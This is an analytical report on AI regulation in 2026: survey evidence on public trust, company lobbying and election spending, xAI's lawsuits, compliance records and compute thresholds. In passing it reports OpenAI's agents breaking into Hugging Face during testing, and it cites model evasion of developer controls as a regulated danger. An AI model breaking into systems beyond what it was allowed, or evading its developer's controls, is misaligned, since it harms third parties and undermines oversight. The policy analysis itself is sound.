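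The country averages do not clearly support the theory that distrustful societies want more regulation. In the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten Brazilians but more than half of Chinese respondents have said that most people can be trusted. If general distrust drove the demand for AI rules, Brazil should rank near the top and China near the bottom, but support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. When Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for differences in age, education, attitudes and other factors, Brazil moved up to second place behind the United Kingdom. With seven countries and a ranking that changes so easily, the comparison provides little evidence for or against the theory of Aghion and his co-authors.

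### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey about particular institutions, conducted for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in March and April 2025. The 2,000 American adults surveyed rated how important it was for a "responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, meaning those that rival or exceed human abilities. Seventy-eight percent gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave a 10.

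Respondents no longer agreed when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked one of the arrangements offered, more than half chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who valued monitoring with people who didn't. For each answer, the model estimates the odds that someone chose it rather than "none of the above". If 20 people chose a multinational partnership and 25 chose "none of the above", the odds of the partnership would be 20/25, or 0.8. The table shows the number by which each extra point on the ten-point scales multiplies the odds.

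| Most trusted to run advanced AI | Each extra point of importance for monitoring | Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 1.23 | × 0.96* |
| U.S. government | × 1.12 | × 1.14 |
| Public-private partnership | × 1.02* | × 1.05* |
| Private firms | × 0.91 | × 1.11 |
| No oversight necessary | × 0.73 | × 1.00* |
| Foreign government | × 0.69 | × 1.12* |

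*Too small to distinguish from no effect.

In the example, one extra point would raise the odds of a multinational partnership from 0.8 to 0.98, so about as many people would choose it as "none of the above". The effect compounds with each point. Compared with an otherwise similar person who rated monitoring at 5, a person who rated it at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, but only about 0.6 times the odds of choosing private firms.

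People who care more about oversight tend to prefer arrangements that involve governments to companies acting alone, which is consistent with what Bullock and colleagues found. Concern about China, by contrast, is associated with trust in American institutions, both public and private. A politician who presents AI as a race against China may therefore increase trust in the companies as well as in the government.

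The popularity of "none of the above" could mean that Americans distrust every available institution. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, and their results lend this some support. People who gave monitoring the highest ratings were more likely to name a multinational partnership or the U.S. government, whereas they should have favored "none of the above" if most people chose it because no institution seemed strict enough. Men and people with household incomes above $50,000 were also more likely to choose a partnership over "none of the above", and these groups tend to answer "don't know" less often in surveys. But women and poorer people might have less reason to trust the institutions on the list. An explicit "not sure" option would have separated people with no opinion from those who distrust every institution.

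A bigger problem is that the survey's wording doesn't separate running an AI system from regulating it. Under every law that now binds frontier developers, the company runs the system and the state supervises. Someone could trust OpenAI to operate its own models and the government to inspect them, but the survey allowed only one answer. Sargent and colleagues reason that the public finds it easier to think about operators than about regulatory design. That may be true, but a question about operators can't show whom people want as a regulator. For example, respondents who chose a multinational partnership might want it to run an international laboratory rather than inspect other developers.

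### What makes regulation seem legitimate

Most of this research measures whether people trust an institution, not whether they think it has the right to be obeyed, which is the question of legitimacy. Lünich and Starke (2026) try to get closer to that question in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*. They reviewed surveys from different countries and concluded that people's judgments of legitimacy depend on transparency, fairness, accountability, performance and who gains or loses. These judgments also vary with culture and knowledge.

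Hermanns and colleagues surveyed 292 people in the European Union and the United States on the balance between innovation and safeguards, and sorted them into four groups:

- Apprehensive Aspirationals understand AI well, are sceptical of it and want strong safeguards.
- Confident Champions are financially secure, trusting and optimistic about AI.
- Traditional Timids are older, know less about AI and are sceptical of it.
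- Permissive Pragmatists are moderately enthusiastic about AI's benefits and oppose extensive government intervention.

Participants from the EU put more emphasis on precaution and fairness, while Americans put more on competence and performance. But a person's group depended more on their knowledge of AI, confidence in their own abilities and socio-economic position than on where they lived. Trust and opposition to regulation also don't always go together, since the people who object to extensive intervention are only moderately keen on AI.

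Hermanns and colleagues interpret these attitudes using the distinction between input and output legitimacy. They count fair procedures, safeguards and accountability as input, and effectiveness, competence and innovation as output. Schmidt would classify some of their input concerns as throughput. They found that people combined the two kinds of concern in different ways instead of trading one for the other. A regulator could therefore lose the same person's support either by treating companies unfairly or by failing to catch a dangerous model.

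The study had only 292 participants, so its four groups average about 73 members each. If half of the participants came from the EU and half from the United States, a group's share would have to differ by about 10 percentage points between the two regions before chance became an unlikely explanation. Methods that sort people into groups also produce groups from almost any data, so someone needs to check whether the same four appear in a new sample. Wanting regulation to be fair or effective is also different from believing that a developer must obey a rule that is neither fair nor effective.

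Trust may also be a result of regulation rather than a cause of it. In Aghion et al.'s model, regulation discourages trust. Most Britons surveyed by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes expected AI rules to have the opposite effect, saying that laws would make them more comfortable with the technology, as Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* also reports. This is only a prediction about their own feelings, but if it is right, a law could reduce the fear that created the demand for it, and support in polls could fall because the law was working.

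### Do voluntary promises reduce the demand for law?

A company that wants to avoid regulation has some reason to win the public's trust. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested one way of doing this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In survey experiments on environmental policy, they varied what companies had voluntarily agreed to do about their environmental impact and measured whether voters, activists and government officials still wanted the government to regulate.

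Fairly modest promises made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The response from activists and officials is notable because they should know better than most voters how little a modest programme might achieve. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the trust surveys, though participants were still answering a survey, not voting on a bill.

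Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 Swiss study on how the government should regulate the conduct of firms abroad. The study suggests that the effect isn't limited to American environmental politics, though it isn't a direct replication because the policy and setting were different.

In six experiments reported in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge, a mild measure that steers consumers towards greener options without forcing them. The nudge was a government policy rather than a company's promise, but it also seemed to solve the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Critics of the White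 House accord could try to show how little it would achieve by pointing out that no authority can enforce it.

The model's invented numbers can illustrate how a promise might affect demand for AI regulation. When half of companies and half of officials are uncivic, companies do $50 of damage and regulation costs $35, so people want regulation. If a promise convinces them that only 30 percent of companies are uncivic, the damage they expect falls to $30, and regulation no longer seems worth $35. They would be right to change their minds if the promise had made companies safer. If it hadn't, they would be $15 worse off without regulation.

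The effect would probably be smaller for AI. The American results suggest that trust alone wouldn't do much. If a promise raised average trust in AI companies by half a point on the seven-point scale, that would be a lot for one announcement. Yet support for slowing AI would fall by only about 0.1 points, even using the larger coefficient in the table (−0.27) and assuming that the relationship is causal. A promise could have a larger effect if it made people less afraid, but it might also make them more afraid. When companies pledge to check that their models do not break into other systems, some readers will learn for the first time that this can happen.

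Six companies signed the accord, and developers that did not sign have not even a moral obligation to follow it. If Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's result carries over, the accord should reduce the demand for law less than an industry-wide agreement would.

No one seems to have run an experiment on whether a promise from AI developers makes people less insistent on a government regulator. *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, by Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman, comes fairly close. It covers four studies on trust in companies and governments as regulators of AI services, including an analysis of multinational survey data and an experiment with Facebook advertisements. It reports that customers prefer governments to firms in this role, but that preference doesn't tell us whether an industry promise would reduce demand for a government regulator.

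Polls from the weeks around the accord also can't show whether it reduced demand for enforceable rules. Quinnipiac interviewed people just before the signing and the Harvard CAPS/Harris results came out afterwards, but the two polls asked different questions. Even if the questions had been identical, the answers would also have reflected other news, including a midterm campaign in which candidates were fighting over data centres. Many respondents may never have heard of the accord.

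Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by randomly dividing 3,000 people into three equal groups. They would tell one group about the accord, tell another about the accord and that nobody can enforce it, and tell the third nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support a law requiring annual audits. With support near 80 percent, the survey could reliably distinguish differences between groups of more than about four percentage points from chance. It should also ask whether a company that had kept its promises would still have to obey the law, since a voluntary promise might reduce support for passing a law without changing people's view of whether firms must follow one.

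## What AI firms say, lobby for, litigate and obey

An AI company can call for regulation at no cost, but it spends money when it campaigns for a law that would bind it, and it may lose sales when it obeys a rule that delays a product. These costly actions are therefore better evidence of acceptance than statements are, although they rarely reveal the company's motive.

### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

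On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements for the most capable models before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for common tests, independent assessments, clear rules for reporting incidents and stronger cybersecurity in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing risk, and that democratically accountable standards should replace this "fragmented system of private governance". This comes close to a claim about legitimacy, because it concerns who should make the rules as well as whether rules would be useful.

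OpenAI used to put more weight on avoiding state rules. In August 2025, seven weeks before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned him that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety". Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI calls its current approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt similar rules which Congress later turns into a national standard. It set out the idea in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June. OpenAI was at least partly trying to influence a law it had reason to expect. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief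 executive, met congressional leaders.

In September the company also endorsed four Californian bills, including the two on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them earlier and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may be true, but the legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement came too late to help them pass. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported around the same time that Newsom had signed two of the four.

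A request from August is better evidence that OpenAI will accept a burden. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked California to add rules to SB 53, including a duty for developers to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems their models had broken into during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before, so the rule would have applied to an embarrassing incident of its own. This duty would do little to create the "regulatory moat" against competitors that Fortune raised as a possibility, because it places no burden on developers whose models don't break into other organizations' systems.

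### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has supported state regulation for longer. In May 2025 it was lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). It preferred federal rules but thought Washington was moving too slowly, so it backed SB 53 before the bill became law, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. By June 2026 the company had decided that laws requiring firms to publish their safety practices were no longer enough, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to play a larger part.

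Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed regular outside evaluations, fines that rise with a developer's global revenue, and some way for government to block dangerous models. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson who said the bill represented the framework's proposals. But the bill differs from the framework in some respects, or at least settles questions the framework left open.

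| Question | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, as Politico reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model? | An agency or a court, depending on which option legislators choose | Only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| How great must the danger be? | A significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people |
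| Which dangers count? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's controls |
| Who pays the evaluator? | Suggests government or pooled funding, and random assignment in high-stakes cases | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| What happens to state law? | It survives unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | The bill overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

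Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft's language resembles SB 53's. But SB 53 uses its figures to help define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for, while the draft uses similar figures to limit what the government may do, and also requires the danger to be imminent. Officials who believed that a model could kill thousands of people next year would have to wait, unless they could persuade a judge that this counted as imminent.

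Anthropic can defend requiring court approval on grounds other than profit, since a judge is a reasonable check on an official who might be mistaken or politically motivated. The framework had already listed court approval as one safeguard against overreach, with provisional orders or faster lawsuits for imminent dangers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. He seems right about the power to halt a model, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before a judge reviews the decision.

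The bill's treatment of state law is harder to reconcile with the company's earlier position. The bill limits itself to three areas, as the framework said federal law should. But it is probably not as strong as the framework's strongest measures if evaluators depend on fees from the developers they judge and no agency can act without a court. Anthropic could answer that the framework offered those measures as options. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so the company may still change it.

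### Positions before and after the veto of SB 1047

In 2024 most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed a stronger bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut down their models, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic withheld support until the legislature had amended the bill, then wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

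| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | State AI laws since then | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Says it supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Thought benefits probably exceeded costs, after amendments | Supported the same three laws | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Set up a super PAC partly to counter state regulation | Refused |
| xAI | Musk favoured it | Sued over three other state laws | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

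AI companies may be more willing to accept regulation now because the laws require less of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. SB 53 dropped the general duty of care and the audits, and required large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety plan that several of them already had.

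But easier laws don't fully explain the companies' support. SB 315 revived SB 1047's requirement for annual audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so it appears to have moved towards accepting at least the audits. Its response to a law that combined audits with a general duty of care would show whether it has changed its mind about SB 1047 as a whole or only about the least expensive part.

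In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the company would not sign the EU code, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they are meeting the AI Act's duties. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal did not change Meta's legal duties, nor does it show that Meta rejects them, since a company can refuse the code and still believe that it must obey the Act. But Meta has to show its compliance in some other way, and the Commission may ask it more questions than it asks the signatories.

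### Election spending

In 2026, AI companies and investors funded both sides of the election fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the network had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want more government oversight. Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reported that Meta had created its own super PAC, which aims partly to counter state regulation.

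Anthropic's roughly $40 million is the most any developer has publicly spent in favour of regulation. The spending shows that the company wants regulation enough to pay for it, but a company that expected to profit from the rules would pay too.

OpenAI's position is more awkward. The company says it is independent of Leading the Future, but Brockman and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). So one of the company's top executives was funding candidates opposed to strict state laws while the company said it supported several of those laws. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because Leading the Future and OpenAI both want a national framework. In September, the month of Lehane's request to Congress, Brockman backed out of giving another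 $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites the New York Times. His reasons could have been political, financial or personal.

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and a group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 39 percent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites figures from CNBC. The side with less money won, so the result is little evidence of what campaign spending can achieve. It could still frighten other legislators, who would see that writing a safety law had brought $8 million in opposition spending.

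After the election, both networks claimed success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First says it spent over $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Most of the money went to primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

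Some of the money paid for advertisements that made no argument about AI. Gold describes one for a Texas Republican that never mentioned AI directly and presented him as a "Trump conservative". The Los Angeles Times found similarly generic advertisements on both sides. If the industry had expected voters to like its position on regulation, it would presumably have explained that position to them.

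### Lawsuits against state laws

A company that sues over a law openly rejects at least part of it. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has brought three of the main cases.

| Law | What it does | xAI's main grounds | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Requires public summaries of training data | Compelled speech, destruction of trade secrets, vagueness | Lower court refused to suspend the law; appeal argued on 18 November |
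| Colorado SB 24-205 | Required care to prevent discrimination by AI systems, plus disclosures | Compelled speech, regulation of conduct outside the state | State replaced the law in May before any ruling |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Bans AI tools that create fake nude images of people | Restriction of speech | Court refused to suspend the law on 4 September; xAI has appealed |

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case with a different argument, that the law itself authorized discrimination by race, sex and religion. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) connects the intervention to the administration's wider campaign against state AI rules. The Minnesota ruling settled little about free speech. The judge refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown it would suffer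 irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

None of these laws concerns catastrophic risk, but the Californian case matters for safety rules because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 also require developers to publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says much depends on which test the judges apply. Few disclosure laws would survive strict scrutiny, the test xAI wants. The lower court used an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. California prefers rational basis review, which gives legislators the most freedom. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the government can usually get this easier test when it requires "purely factual and non-controversial information".

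A list of data sources fits that description better than much of what SB 53 requires. A developer's published assessment of catastrophic risk, for example, is a judgment on which people disagree. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with X Corp., Musk's social media company, against a California law requiring platforms to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, partly because the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. xAI could therefore lose over training data without settling whether SB 53 is constitutional.

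xAI seems likely to lose its challenge to California's AI disclosure law. The Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical at the hearing and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

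By going to court, xAI accepts that judges can decide whether AB 2013 binds it. It doesn't accept that a legislature may order a developer to describe its product, which is a serious objection to the whole method of SB 53. Its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted more and are complying with AB 2013, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over its use of news articles, so it has no reason to flatter the company. But a high-level summary is enough to comply with AB 2013, and publishing one probably costs less than a lawsuit.

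### What companies do once a rule applies

The longest record of compliance with an AI audit law comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

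The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Each employer decides whether its tools do. An employer that decides they don't can publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether it is exempt or in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A frontier developer has less discretion over whether a rule applies to it, because training compute and revenue are easier to measure than a tool's influence on a hiring manager. But it has similar discretion in deciding whether an event was serious enough to count as a safety incident.

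The city also enforced the law weakly. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had already examined and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city had detected about 6 percent of them. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation, and each day counts separately, so an employer that ignored the law for a month would risk about $45,000. At a 6 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty would be around $2,700, probably less than the price of an audit. Deterrence theory predicts widespread neglect under those conditions, and the sparse record is consistent with that prediction. Employers with a strong sense of duty would have published more, unless most employers were exempt.

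Voluntary commitments have a mixed record too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made promises to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public evidence for each promise in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half, and the average for the security of model weights was 17 percent. The scores measure what companies disclose, and companies have good reason to keep some of their security secret, so 17 percent probably understates what they do. It is still a poor result, because the promise was mainly meant to reassure the public, who can't check whether it was kept.

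Companies also interpret their promises in their own favour. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute was largely about whether an experimental version open to the public counts as a release, and nobody had the authority to decide.

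The first prominent dispute under SB 53 was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and it called the existing wording ambiguous.

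Both readings may be defensible, which is a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a developer to follow its own plan, so the developer benefits from writing that plan vaguely. One strength of the law is that the state's attorney general can now ask a court to decide whether OpenAI's conduct matched its framework, whereas before 2026 a critic who found a gap could only complain.

Europe has produced less evidence so far. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so before then a company's signature on the code showed what it was willing to promise under the threat of later enforcement.

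The most expensive known case of a frontier developer complying with a government order began in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models under a law that Congress did not write for AI safety. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company halted access to two of the models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions. LawAI described the order as a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made federal legislation urgent.

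Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, then proposed a law under which only a judge could suspend a model. This fits the distinction between obeying an order and thinking it rightful, although the company had other reasons to obey, since violating export controls can be a crime. The order did not necessarily cause the draft bill, because the framework had already suggested court approval as an option. If the company objected to the order, it seems to have objected to how the government decided, not to the idea that a government could stop a model. The bill's drafters would have to settle whether its ban on suspensions would cover an export control.

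### What technical staff think

Executives speak for their companies, but engineers and researchers would do most of the work these rules require. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, including some from companies that were lobbying against it. The letter shows that some employees disagreed with their companies, but the signers were self-selected, so it can't show what most employees thought.

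*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in an online master's programme. The students were not frontier researchers. Most already worked in computing, but only about 12 percent (50 people) worked directly in AI. They answered in spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

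The students supported the use of AI much more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups supported government regulation almost equally, differing by only 0.02 points. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so any real gap is probably small. The students did support "careful management" of AI more than the public did, by 0.28 points. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest, partly from earlier surveys, that experts may lean towards softer forms of governance such as professional standards.

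This is evidence against the idea that people who understand the technology reject regulation. It doesn't show what staff at a frontier developer would think of an audit that delayed their own model. The students were also younger, richer and less individualistic than the public, so their technical training may not explain their answers.

### Smaller developers and open models

Much of the industry would be exempt from these audits. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their heavier duties for large firms. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Lehane wants the rules to apply to a few well-resourced laboratories, not start-ups.

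Small developers still have reasons for concern. They may expect to grow past a threshold, and might then have to hire people for work that an established laboratory's staff already do. Small companies also build products on other companies' models, so an order taking one of those models offline would affect them, even though they would have had no hearing.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, object that many of the proposed duties depend on a developer controlling its model after release. A revenue exemption would not fully resolve this. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's safeguards overnight and watch for misuse, but a company that has published its weights can do neither for copies running on other people's computers. The AI Act lets the Commission order a recall, and Anthropic's framework would in extreme cases let an agency restrict access to a model already in use.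 The developer of an open model could comply only by closing its own download page. The framework also treats the unauthorized copying of weights as a critical incident, whereas open developers deliberately let the public copy theirs.

Open developers conclude that such rules favour closed companies, even if nobody intended them to. Lehane seems to accept part of this argument, writing that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and that most open models don't compete at the frontier. His position accommodates open models behind the frontier but offers little to anyone who wants to publish one at the frontier.

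The usual answer is that the loss of control is itself the danger. If a company can't withdraw a model, outsiders have a stronger case for testing it before release. This is persuasive for a model that could really help someone build a weapon, but it justifies a pre-release test, not duties that an open developer can't perform. A law could require the same pre-release test of all frontier developers, and later monitoring only from those able to do it.

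Smaller companies sometimes object to rules but comply anyway. In July 2025 Mistral, a French developer of open models, joined dozens of European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. It signed the code of practice the same month, evidently thinking that it could dispute the timetable and still follow the rules.

### Why a company would ask for regulation

A developer that asks for binding rules may sincerely accept them, may want one national rule in place of many state ones, or may hope to gain an advantage over its rivals. These motives predict different behaviour, but they can coexist, and executives in the same company may have different motives.

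A company that mainly wants uniform rules should care most about preemption. It would support a weak federal law that displaced state laws and have little interest in a strong one that didn't. OpenAI's 2025 letter and the money behind Leading the Future fit this pattern well. OpenAI's later support for state laws fits less well, although reverse federalism would also end in a single standard. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it fought preemption in 2025 but included a version of it in its own bill in 2026. Uniformity is a legitimate aim, since one thorough report may do more for safety than several slightly different ones.

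OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked lawmakers to exempt small developers. That is evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, but the competitors that worry them are probably other large laboratories, foreign developers and producers of free open models rather than start-ups. An audit requirement costs least for a company that already has evaluators, security staff and published risk reports. To test whether companies want rules that hamper their competitors, a researcher could list each company's specific requests and work out which developers each request would burden most. OpenAI's proposal on break-ins would have burdened OpenAI more than most developers. Closed developers would bear almost no burden from rules that assume a developer still controls its model after release.

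Companies that expect a harsh law also have a defensive motive to propose a milder one, and from outside this motive is hard to distinguish from sincere support. By the autumn of 2026 Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent systems, and Democrats were about to win both houses of Congress. The Associated Press reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. If fear of a harsher law is driving their requests, they should ask for less regulation when that threat recedes. They might have done so after a Republican victory, but Democrats won.

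A company that sincerely accepts safety rules should keep accepting them even without all these advantages. If it believes legislatures are entitled to set such rules, it would support a provision that costs it more than its rivals, continue its audits after the state cut its enforcement budget, and tell its auditor about a problem the auditor would have missed. Researchers can check the first two in public records. For the third they would need internal documents or interviews, which they rarely get unless a court or legislature compels disclosure.

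Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may soon provide a clearer test of whether AI companies accept regulation or mainly want uniform rules. Lau and colleagues reported that the bill would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so it would add duties for the largest developers without giving them a uniform rule. A company that mainly wanted uniformity would have little reason to back it. Anthropic says in its framework that states should keep their authority unless Congress passes something at least as strong, and OpenAI says it will support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". Their claims to accept regulation will be much more credible if they lobby for the revised bill. If they go back to asking for preemption first, a desire for uniformity will better explain their position.

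## Whether training compute is a defensible trigger for legal duties

A company can accept the duties in an AI law and still think that a compute threshold applies them to the wrong firms. If two models are equally dangerous and only one took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its developer can fairly ask why it alone must notify the European Commission. Most members of the public can't tell whether 10²⁵ is strict or lenient, so they have to rely on experts, who also disagree. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model reaches SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the AI research organization Epoch AI, puts xAI's Grok-3, released seven months before California enacted the law, at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

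### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. For each token of training text, the computer does two things:

1. It makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations.
2. It works backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the model. This means calculating how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result, at about 2 operations per parameter for each, or 4 in total.

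That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Epoch's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about the same size, is 3.8 × 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶ without enlarging the model, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

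The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A regulator can check the result against the hardware. If the developer used 16,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40 percent of that speed, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 65 days. If the developer reported three weeks, one of its figures would be wrong.

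### What happens at each line

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its provider takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the provider can contest this by arguing either that the model lacks such capabilities or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the second argument is for exceptional cases. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. It can change the threshold without a new statute, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology.

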